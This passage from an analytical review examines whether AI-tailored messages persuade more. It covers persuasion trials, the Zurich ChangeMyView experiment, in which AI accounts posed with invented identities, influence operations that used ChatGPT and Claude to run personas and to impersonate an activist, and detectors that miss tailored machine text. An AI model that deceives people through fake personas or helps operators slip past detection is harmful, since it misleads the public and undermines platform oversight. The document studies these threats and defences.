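Supporters of tailoring often cite a figure from Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had people debate political and social questions in writing with either GPT-4 or another person. They gave some debaters their opponent's demographic details. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion from tailoring.

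Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an ordinary debater had a 50% chance of raising someone's agreement, odds 81.2% higher would mean a 64% chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 26.0% to 160.7%, which in this example means a chance between 56% and 72%.

But the 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal details to human debaters without them, so it combines the effect of the details with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. *Sensed but Not Told* more accurately reports that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information. Without that information, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than people. This is only weak evidence that the details helped, because the difference between a significant and a non-significant result can be due to chance, especially in small samples. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025),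 in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, list only 300 participants for each comparison.

A meta-analysis of 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, with 17,422 participants, found almost no average difference in persuasiveness (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53). Only one of the 12 involved tailoring, so the average is weak evidence about tailoring's effect. More recent systems appear to be more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against opponents who included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. As AI becomes more persuasive in general, comparing it with human writers becomes an even worse way to measure what tailoring adds.

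### Tailoring compared with other levers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, covering 707 political issues, that were large enough to measure a small effect. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which usually tried to persuade them of a position chosen in advance.

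The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways. First, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. Second, they fine-tuned models on conversations paired with such explanations and nine personal and political details about each participant. Third, they trained another model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies using all this information. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

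The earlier trials could not have found an effect this small. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial needs about 34,000 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of 0.43 points 80% of the time.

The table compares tailoring with other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in the same experiments.

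| Change | Added effect in points (95% confidence interval where reported) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the participant, average of all methods | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Ten times as much computation in training the model | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open-weight models | 2.32 |
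| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.94 with GPT-4o, 3.60 with GPT-4.5 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence had about five times the effect of tailoring. Models that made more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. Telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked significantly better here than moral reframing, which had looked promising in earlier research.

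These "facts" were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims themselves don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one Llama model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. The results suggest that a large amount of apparent evidence persuades people whether or not it is true. That matters more for disinformation than the small gain from tailoring, though the participants discussed political opinions, not specific false narratives.

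### Trials with false claims

Hardly any trials have tested tailored falsehoods. Gabriel and colleagues (2024) tested tailored explanations that help readers judge whether a headline is reliable, so their experiment is evidence about corrections. Leite and colleagues instead cite it as evidence that false headlines tailored to readers' demographics and beliefs are often more convincing than generic ones. The propaganda study in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues had 4,116 participants, but its messages were not tailored to them.

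The closest to a direct test is still the party experiment by Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues. For the claim that US elections are rigged, GPT-4's messages imitating the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than its ordinary message. Evidence is scarce partly for ethical reasons. To test whether tailored disinformation works, researchers have to try to deceive people with it, and even a careful explanation afterwards may not undo the effect.

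### The Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-controlled accounts to post more than a thousand comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The experiment avoided the artificial setting of a survey, but it raised serious ethical problems because the forum's members did not know that an AI was arguing with them or that they were part of an experiment.

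The team compared three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the model received only the post. For personalised replies, it also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's earlier posts. For the third kind, the team adapted a model to the community by fine-tuning it on past replies that had earned a delta for changing a poster's mind.

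According to the researchers' draft, 18% of the personalised replies earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those adapted to the community. The experiment was too small to distinguish the difference between personalised and generic replies from chance. The community-adapted replies, which were the closest test of persuading a group in its own style, did about half as well as the generic ones. The style may have put people off, but fine-tuning could also have weakened the arguments, for example by teaching the model to write as briefly as the forum's members do.

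The draft put the rate for human replies at about 3%, which made the AI look several times more persuasive than people. That comparison is unreliable because nobody assigned posts at random to human and AI writers, and many human replies are passing remarks. The AI also invented personal experiences in some replies, posing in different comments as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Some posters may have awarded deltas because of these invented experiences.

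The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Their rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had asked the members for consent. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the university issued a warning to the lead researcher and Reddit threatened legal action, the team decided not to publish. The percentages therefore come from an unpublished draft, and other researchers don't have the full data they would need to check them.

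### Ads, donations and advice

Few of these experiments measured what people did. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran real ads on Meta's platforms in the UK for a travel article. Each ad addressed women, men, adults under 25, or adults aged 55 and over. Language models tailored the ads by changing the tone and language, adding themes the group might like, or stressing the parts of the article most likely to appeal to it. On average, over 600 people saw each version.

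None of the three methods reliably increased the share of people who liked, shared, saved or commented on an ad. Among older adults, 14% of those who saw the ad with adapted tone and language engaged with it, significantly fewer than the 19% who engaged with the untailored ad. This resembles the poor reception of elderspeak, but Meta's system chose which people in each audience saw an ad, so the difference may not be due to the text alone. In a separate survey, older adults picked the version with adapted tone and language as the one that people like them would prefer, so a propagandist who tested the ads with a survey might have chosen the version that drew less engagement.

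In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, personalised donation requests raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. In the second study, the human participants who wrote messages addressed their own demographic group, which is easier than writing for several groups of strangers.

Tailoring might work better over time, as a model gathers information about someone. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 992 people, who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the person, another had their previous conversations, and a third had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire. People noticed the tailoring, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or more likely to accept impossible suggestions, which the researchers used to test for over-reliance.

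After the first conversation, people were less willing to follow advice from the tailored chatbots than from the untailored one, by 0.35 standard deviations for the chatbot with a memory and 0.41 for the one with the questionnaire. The memory was empty on the first day, so that chatbot's lower score may come from the instruction to personalise its answers, which the untailored chatbot did not get. The gap later narrowed for the chatbot with the questionnaire. These people wanted advice and knew they were talking to an AI, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about covert political persuasion.

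Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 studies in a meta-analysis, *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*. They examined both steps of the method that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica made famous, guessing people's personalities from their online behaviour and then tailoring messages to the guess. Online behaviour predicted only about 5% of the variation in personality, and messages tailored to personality had a negligible effect on what people did.

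The errors in the two steps compound. A guess that predicts 5% of the variation in personality has a correlation of about 0.22 with the truth. If matching a message to someone's real personality had an effect of r = 0.10, matching it to the guess would have an effect of only about 0.02. The average result in advertising research is slightly more favourable. MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study* describes a meta-analysis by Yeo, Chu and Li that found a small advantage for personalised ads across 114 effect sizes.

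### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Simchon and colleagues compared a matching ad with a mismatched one, and the 81.2% from Salvi and colleagues comes from comparing GPT-4 with people. Both comparisons can produce a large effect even if a tailored message is no better than a good generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with generic ones by the same model and found no advantage from tailoring. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, every persuasive text is tailored, and only the control group gets a neutral, untailored text. A difference between those groups would combine the effect of tailoring with the effect of reading any persuasive argument.

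A study's result also depends on which outcome it measures. Teeny and Matz criticised the trial by Hackenburg and Margetts, arguing that GPT-4 had barely tailored the messages and that demographics are too crude a basis for tailoring. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point but answered that real campaigns have demographic data and rarely psychological profiles. They added that they had measured changes in attitude, which several of the opposing studies had not. In their trial, readers were about 4 percentage points more likely to say that a tailored message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves, but the tailored messages changed their opinions no more than the generic ones did.

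Results from conversations and single messages are also hard to compare. Even an untailored chatbot can adapt to a participant by responding to their objections, so a profile may add less. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that it was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message. The two results are compatible, because an extra 41% on a shift of 3 points is about 1.2 points, which is less than Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect.

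The trials give little evidence that information about an individual works better than the name of a group. Hackenburg and Margetts found that nine details worked no better than one, and in the British experiments even people's own explanations of their opinions added less than a point. However, most of these trials gave the model a person's answers to survey questions rather than a collection of their own posts. The Zurich team used old posts, but only to guess at demographics and politics.

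### What one point means for a million readers

A rise in average agreement doesn't show how many people a message converted. Suppose that a million people read a message that raises their average agreement by one point on a 100-point scale. Perhaps 1% of them, or 10,000 people, went from complete disagreement to complete agreement and nobody else moved, or perhaps everyone moved by one point and most of those who disagreed still do.

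If everyone moves by one point and opinions are spread evenly across the scale, 10,000 people cross the midpoint from disagreement to agreement. If most people hold strong views at either end, far fewer cross it. Tailoring would account for only part of the shift. If opinions are spread evenly, a shift of 0.43 points moves 4,300 people across the midpoint.

Simchon and colleagues estimated a much larger number, 2,490 people in every 100,000, or 24,900 in a million. They simulated ratings for ads that fitted the reader perfectly and for ads with a typical mismatch, and counted a person as persuaded if the better fit moved their rating past the midpoint of the five-point scale. This is an estimate of how many more people would find the ad persuasive, and some of them may already have agreed with it.

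All these calculations assume that people read the message. Participants in experiments are paid to read, while a post in a feed competes with everything else on the screen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* lists the difficulty of reaching a target audience as one reason people have overestimated AI's effect on elections. If a platform shows the post to a million people and only one in ten reads it properly, the 4,300 falls to 430.

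Tailoring can also change who sees a message. El Fraihi and colleagues also placed ads without specifying an audience and let Meta's system determine who saw them. Adults aged 55 and over made up about 14% of the people reached by an ad without text, but only about 8% when the ad's language was tailored to them. That drop would outweigh any plausible gain in persuasion. Ads tailored to women, however, reached a larger share of women, with the share of men falling from about 63% to 54%. The effect of tailoring on an audience may therefore depend more on the platform's algorithm than on the readers' psychology.

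Most of the effect may also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. If the same share of a post's effect remained, about 170 of the 430 people would still be on the other side of the midpoint. The effect of a short post might well fade faster than that of a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

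The participants in these trials heard only one side. In an election, journalists check claims, friends argue, and opponents reply and can use the same models to tailor their replies. Warning readers may not be enough, since Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that targeted ads kept their persuasive advantage despite warnings.

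Other omissions make the estimate too low. The trials mostly tested a single message or conversation, while a campaign can repeat a claim for months in different words and through different accounts. Nobody has measured how these effects add up. Tailoring also takes almost no extra effort when a model is already writing the text, so even 170 people in a million could make it worthwhile in a very close election.

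## What influence operations have done with tailored text

An *influence operation* is an organised, usually covert effort to shift opinion or behaviour through published content. Most public evidence of how such operations use language models comes from the companies that run the models. These companies can read an operator's requests, including any instructions about the intended audience, which outsiders almost never see. Once the operator posts the text elsewhere, the companies can track it only through public traces. They also see only their own users. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record of requests with any company, so the known cases may not be typical.

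OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which has six categories, to describe how far an operation spread. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The scale measures where content went and how many people could have seen it, not whether anyone believed it.

### A fake research institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely based in Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The operators wrote their requests in Russian and asked for social media comments, mostly in English, without linguistic clues that a Russian had written them. Some comments appeared under the institute's name and others under accounts that looked like those of ordinary users.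 One operator also had ChatGPT write German posts criticising Ukraine and the German government for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). The operators tailored the language and the apparent writer, but OpenAI doesn't report any attempt to imitate how a particular community writes.

ChatGPT's part in the operation was fairly small. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* says the operators used ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers and an index of countries' sovereignty. But OpenAI says its models wrote neither the articles nor the country reports on the website, and that 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copied from elsewhere. Another text on the website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, which suggests machine translation.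 The operators left this clue on the website, although they had asked ChatGPT to keep similar ones out of the comments.

The posts typically got few views. The operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but a follower count doesn't show how many people read a post. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three, meaning it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute rejected the allegations after Le Monde reported them. OpenAI found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia.

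### Influence for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment. The business used Claude, Anthropic's model, to keep the personas consistent, write replies in suitable languages and decide when an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The clients' messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm a link to any state.

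The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The number of accounts they engaged with is weak evidence of influence, because an account can like or reply to a stranger's post without the stranger noticing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces a more recent operation, a network of about 70 fake local news sites, to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operators had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences and add a political angle to stories that had none. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists, and used more than 250 fake accounts on X to promote them.

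PerDisNews and AI-TRAITS gave their models a similar task, so those experiments resemble something that operators do. But Anthropic saw little engagement from real readers and no evidence that the articles spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. It placed the network in Category Two.

### From whole countries to one activist

The table shows six of the other cases in Anthropic's 2026 report.

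| Operation | Audience | Tailoring | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts by a Kenyan marketer | Kenyan social media users | Batches of 50 posts made to sound spontaneous | One |
| Election platform linked to a Turkish company | Malaysian voters | Targeting by constituency, with themes of race, religion and royalty | Two |
| Impersonation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | One activist's contacts | Imitation of the activist's writing | Two |
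| Fake news favouring Bangladesh's Awami League | Rural supporters with limited literacy | Simple, aggressive stories in Bengali | Three |
| Campaigns by three Iranian state-aligned bodies | Readers in Iran and abroad | Text in six languages, made to seem independent of the state | Three |
| Russian-run radio and online content | People in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts presented as the work of a local station | Four |

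Anthropic doesn't seem to apply the categories quite consistently. It rated the Bangladeshi operation higher than the Iranian impersonation because matching videos had appeared on several channels and platforms. But it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, and the impersonators' organisation had its own television and radio outlets.

The Bangladeshi operator also had a cruder idea of tailoring than PerDisNews did. PerDisNews described rural residents' values and circumstances, while the operator mostly wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to understand.

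There is much better evidence of what the Malaysian platform's builders intended than of what effect it had. They loaded data on millions of voters, covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies and advertised a "military-grade" system. Their dashboard showed figures in the millions for one official's account, but these were likes and views that the fake accounts had generated. Users could set how many artificial views each target received. Anthropic found no sign that the content had spread into real communities.

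The Iranian impersonation is the clearest known case of imitating an individual's style. The operators told an AI agent running on Claude to read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his way of writing and hold political conversations with his contacts from a cloned account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The agent had far more text to learn from than Gupta and Ishihara's models, which were given three reviews per person. However, Anthropic reports no measurement of how closely the agent matched his style. The contacts had little reason to examine the style, since the account seemed to belong to someone they knew.

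The same operators collected posts from over 500 channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Anthropic thinks they probably did this to tailor messages to each group.

### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy is a Chinese company that analyses public opinion for businesses and the government. In 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed a leak of its internal documents, which they have since published in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The 399 pages describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that would follow political debates, build profiles of individuals and write messages to suit them.

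Much of this evidence is GoLaxy's description of its own product. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) notes that the documents do not make clear whether GoLaxy ever used GoPro to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically, although Goldstein and Benson called AI-driven propaganda "operational". Goldstein was more cautious in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, where he said that generative AI can create personas that are "in theory, tailored to the individual".

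The documents are better evidence of data collection and of older campaigns. According to The New York Times, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts while trying to counter opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 security law, and pushed messages that played down the dissent. During China's Covid lockdowns, it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of Chinese policy, apparently without much effect. In December 2023, it recommended messages to exploit divisions in Taiwan before an election. The Hong Kong law came two years before ChatGPT, so that campaign is poor evidence of what a modern model can do with a person's profile.

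Taipei Times (2026) reports that further GoLaxy documents, collected by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, describe a database of Taiwanese politicians and a plan for tailored campaigns to divide Taiwanese society. GoLaxy also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. But Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy's active operations seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific, and US officials saw no evidence of any in the United States. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections.

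### The 2026 US midterms

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), a Bloomberg report published less than three weeks before the November 2026 US midterms, describes foreign campaigns aimed at American voters. It cites independent researchers and unnamed people familiar with US intelligence. One source said that Russian campaigns were trying to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, Chinese campaigns were focusing on particular races, and Iranian campaigns were trying to undermine trust in elections generally.

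The article supports less than its headline suggests. All three countries have used AI in influence campaigns and had campaigns under way in the United States, but it was not clear that they were using the new AI tactics on the midterms. Choosing which politician to attack is also different from tailoring the text of the attack to its readers.

AI companies have documented some influence operations aimed at Americans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, likely from China, that the company banned in connection with such operations. Drozdiak also reports that in October OpenAI found Iranian operators had used AI to refine articles and pitches to editors, and had placed work with a dozen online outlets around the world. Some of the operators' material concerned US politics. To get an article past an editor, an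 operator has to match the outlet's style, but then also reaches the outlet's existing readers.

### How much disinformation language models write

In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for machine-written text in MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts containing claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They used two detectors and counted a post as machine-written only if one was completely certain and the other did not completely disagree. The share of posts counted as machine-written rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in the first months of 2024.

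Since ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, most of the posts flagged that year are probably false positives or the work of older tools, such as translation programs. If they are all false positives and the false positive rate stayed the same, subtracting the 0.93% flagged in 2021 from the 2.15% flagged in 2024 leaves 1.22% of the 2024 posts as correct detections. The method caught only about half of the machine-written posts in a benchmark of social media posts, so the true share in 2024 would be about 2.5%. That is close to the published figure, but only because the false positives and the missed posts roughly cancel out.

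On the same assumptions, people wrote about half of the posts that the method flagged in 2023. Macko and colleagues instead assume that machines wrote at least 93% of the flagged posts, because that was the lowest share in any of their benchmarks. But machines wrote at least half the texts in every benchmark, and a detector's flags are much less reliable when machine-written posts are rare. The upward trend is therefore better evidence than any single flagged post.

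The share was highest in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%), though the detectors may make more mistakes in some languages than in others. In a separate collection of English news about US elections, the method flagged 3.27% of fake articles and 2.61% of real ones, but Macko and colleagues conclude that their results do not show significantly more use of language models for disinformation than for legitimate writing.

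More recent counts suggest that machine-written text has become much more common in general. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages that a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. With AI text this common, the share of disinformation that contains it could rise steeply even if no organised operation changed its methods.

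Earlier evidence pointed to faster adoption by unreliable sites. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a study of 15 million news articles in which, by mid-2023, the share of AI-generated articles had grown by 57% on mainstream sites and by 474% on misinformation and propaganda sites. These increases are relative, so the share on misinformation and propaganda sites may still have been small. A rise from 1% to 5.7%, for example, is an increase of 470%.

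Fact-checkers often can't tell whether AI was involved. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 articles in which the British organisation Full Fact had raised the possibility of AI generation or manipulation. In 33 of these, Full Fact said unequivocally that AI had played a part, and in another 13 it was almost certain. None of these counts measures tailoring, because a detector can estimate whether a model wrote a post but not which readers the operator was targeting.

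### Is distribution the real limit?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown because false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet the average internet user read very few of them. A small group of very active users did most of the reading, and they sought the stories out because they were strongly partisan or had little trust in institutions. Increasing the supply doesn't increase demand, and people's attention is limited.

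They similarly argue that a language model can tailor a message to a particular reader but doesn't improve the systems that deliver messages. The cost of reaching readers therefore remains the bottleneck, and many readers ignore political messages anyway.

The cases since then mostly support them. Anthropic found that most of the content in its 2026 cases drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media outlets. The one operation in Category Four had a radio station that researchers had traced to Russia's Wagner Group, and the station would have had listeners without AI. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) also treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question. Still, Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, and operations skilled enough to avoid detection would not appear in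 any report.

The bottleneck argument applies better to ads and news sites than to fake personas. An account that joins a forum or answers a comment reaches readers without buying an ad. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, argue that networks of AI personas could enter communities this way, talk with members, build credibility over time and make an opinion look widely shared. Each persona would need a long series of messages that fit the community and the conversation. Paying people to write them is expensive, so cheap tailoring could matter more here than for a single article.

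In 2023 Simon and colleagues set aside as "entirely speculative" the idea that chatbots could form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. The impersonation of the Iranian activist comes close, since the operators used the cloned accounts to send a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts. However, they used a real man's existing relationships instead of having a chatbot build new ones, and the audience was tiny. The persuasion trials don't settle the matter either, because they tested messages and conversations, not the effect of seeing dozens of apparent neighbours agree.

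Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with strong media. Schroeder and colleagues studied Mali and Ethiopia, where conflict and pressure on journalists make false claims harder to check. They note that only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits an online campaign's direct reach. But many journalists, politicians and religious leaders are online, and they can repeat a claim on the radio or in conversation to people who never see the fake account behind it.

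### Autonomous persona networks

Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence, as of October 2026, that fully autonomous "AI swarms" were running influence operations at scale. They define a swarm as several AI agents that keep their identities or roles over time, share information, adapt to how people respond, and pursue a common goal with some independence from their operators. A thousand accounts that repost prepared messages on a schedule would not qualify.

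Schroeder and colleagues describe four levels of automation. At the first, people use a model to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, many accounts have distinct identities, but people still direct them. At the third, agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, which they consider speculative, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

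The documented cases mostly fit the first two levels. The Kenyan marketer chose the topics and talking points and had Claude turn them into posts. The 2025 influence-for-hire business went further, because Claude also decided when each persona would act. The Bangladeshi operation needed little human attention, but its software did not adapt. It requested fixed batches of stories and queued the videos up to a month ahead. The Iranian impersonators' agent kept long-term memory files and could work without someone directing each session, but a committee still approved content.

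Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to become common before fully autonomous ones do. Local people can supply established accounts, cultural knowledge and political judgement, while models produce large amounts of varied text. Combining the two is especially useful in many African languages, which current models handle much less well than English. The software that platforms use to find such campaigns has the same weakness, so an operator who hires a few fluent speakers may face less effective moderation than one who writes in English.

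## Detecting tailored text as machine-written

A social media platform rarely sees the request behind a post, so it can run a detector on the text to judge whether a language model wrote it. *Statistical detectors* measure how predictable a text is to a language model, while *trained classifiers* learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Both work without a watermark, a hidden signal that a developer can add to a model's output, but they depend on the text's wording, which tailoring changes.

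### Measuring how predictable a text is

Language models tend to choose words that are probable in their context. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes an early tool, GLTR, that showed how predictable each word was, which helped people recognise machine text. Statistical detectors automate this check by using a language model to calculate how probable each word was, given the words before it.

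The simplest score is the average *log-likelihood*. If p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ that of the second, and n the number of words, the score is

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, and a score closer to zero means a more predictable text. If the three words of a text had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, their natural logarithms would be −0.69, −1.39 and −0.69, which average −0.92. A second text with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.2 would average −2.30. A log-likelihood detector would rate the first text as more likely to come from a machine.

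Predictability depends on the subject as well as the writer, which complicates detection. A person's pancake recipe may be more predictable than a model's account of a strange dream. Fast-DetectGPT reduces this problem by comparing a text with alternatives. *StyleDecipher* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a more efficient version of DetectGPT, which slightly altered a text and checked how much its probability changed.

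For each word in a text, Fast-DetectGPT uses a language model to sample alternatives that could follow the same preceding words. It subtracts the alternatives' average log-likelihood from the text's own, then divides the difference by the alternatives' standard deviation. If the alternatives average −2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a text at −2.1 scores 3 and a text at −2.4 scores 0. The higher score suggests that a machine wrote the text, because its words are more predictable than the alternatives usually are in the same context.

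Binoculars uses two similar language models. It measures how unlikely the text is according to one model and divides this by how unlikely the other model's predictions are according to the first. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so much of its effect cancels out. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

All these scores would ideally use probabilities from the model that wrote the text. Outsiders usually don't know which model that was, so researchers substitute an open-weight one, and results vary a lot depending on which model wrote the text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) cites a test in which Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.55 on text by Claude, but at least 0.88 on text by several other models. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026), every detector did worse on shorter texts and on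 texts generated with more random word choice.

### Learning from labelled examples

To build a trained classifier, developers collect texts by people and by machines, label them, and fine-tune a language model to tell them apart. The model is often RoBERTa, a small one that analyzes text rather than generating it. Developers don't have to specify which features matter, so the classifier can use any difference between the two collections, including accidental ones such as subject matter.

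A classifier can therefore do very well on text like its training examples and poorly on other text. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, note that classifiers trained on the output of older models don't generalise to newer ones. But they also cite a comparison in which a trained classifier did better than statistical detectors on unfamiliar subjects and models, so neither method is always safer. A survey summarised in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* found that no single feature reliably separates human from machine text, and that the most useful features vary by model and dataset. A detector's results on ordinary machine text therefore poorly predict its results on tailored text.

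### Tailored news articles

Zugecova and colleagues ran three detectors on the PerDisNews articles. Two were trained classifiers, one based on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Longformer, a model designed for long documents. The third was Binoculars. For each kind of request, the table shows the share of the 756 articles that each detector flagged.

| Detector | No target group | Group named | Group described in detail |
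|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 classifier | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Longformer classifier | 0.897 | 0.852 | 0.833 |
| Binoculars | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.803 |
| Average | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.877 |

The average true positive rate fell by about three percentage points, so the share of articles that escaped detection rose by about a third, from 9.1% to 12.3%. Most of the change came from the Longformer classifier, which missed 48 more articles with detailed tailoring than without any. The Gemma classifier missed three articles in each condition.

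The Gemma and Longformer classifiers each had an AUROC of 0.97 on untailored disinformation, but only one of them got worse when the articles were tailored. A good score on untailored text therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will work well on tailored text, and a fall in the average score across detectors doesn't mean that every detector got worse.

The cause of the fall is uncertain. Zugecova and colleagues speculate that detectors' training data contains little tailored text, and they acknowledge that other differences between the requests, such as length, may have contributed. Refusals and disclaimers don't explain the fall, because although they were slightly harder to detect than ordinary articles, they were rarer among the tailored texts. Removing them would probably widen the gap.

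The high rates also give little indication of how often the detectors would mistake human writing for machine text. The team set the thresholds using articles from the earlier study by Vykopal and colleagues, choosing the values that gave the largest difference between the true and false positive rates. Only 73 of those articles were written by humans, so misclassifying one changes the false positive rate by 1.4 percentage points. The Gemma classifier's threshold was 0.9995 out of a maximum of 1, which may mean that some of the human articles scored almost as high as the machine ones. PerDisNews contains no human-written articles for the same target groups, so the detectors' false positive rate on such articles is unknown.

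### Tailored posts in ten languages

Macko tested detection on the social media posts from the ten-language study. The main results are averages over three trained classifiers, which flagged about 77% of the posts overall. On a varied multilingual collection, these classifiers had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, used only for comparison, had AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.54 on that collection, barely better than guessing.

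Posts that were better tailored to their platform were more likely to escape detection. After Macko removed refusals and posts with stray code or other noise, the classifiers flagged 93% of the posts that showed no tailoring to the platform and 67% of those with the highest score. The pattern for target groups was weaker and less regular. The classifiers flagged 80% of posts that showed no tailoring to the group and 72% of well-tailored ones.

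Those comparisons don't show that tailoring makes a text harder to detect. The two Gemma 3 models wrote the best-tailored posts, and the larger one was also the hardest model to detect, with a detection rate of 56% across all languages and 37% in English. Two small Qwen models tailored much less well, and the classifiers caught at least 94% of their posts. The well-tailored posts may therefore have escaped detection partly because a better model wrote them. Comparing each model's well-tailored posts with its own badly tailored ones would be more informative.

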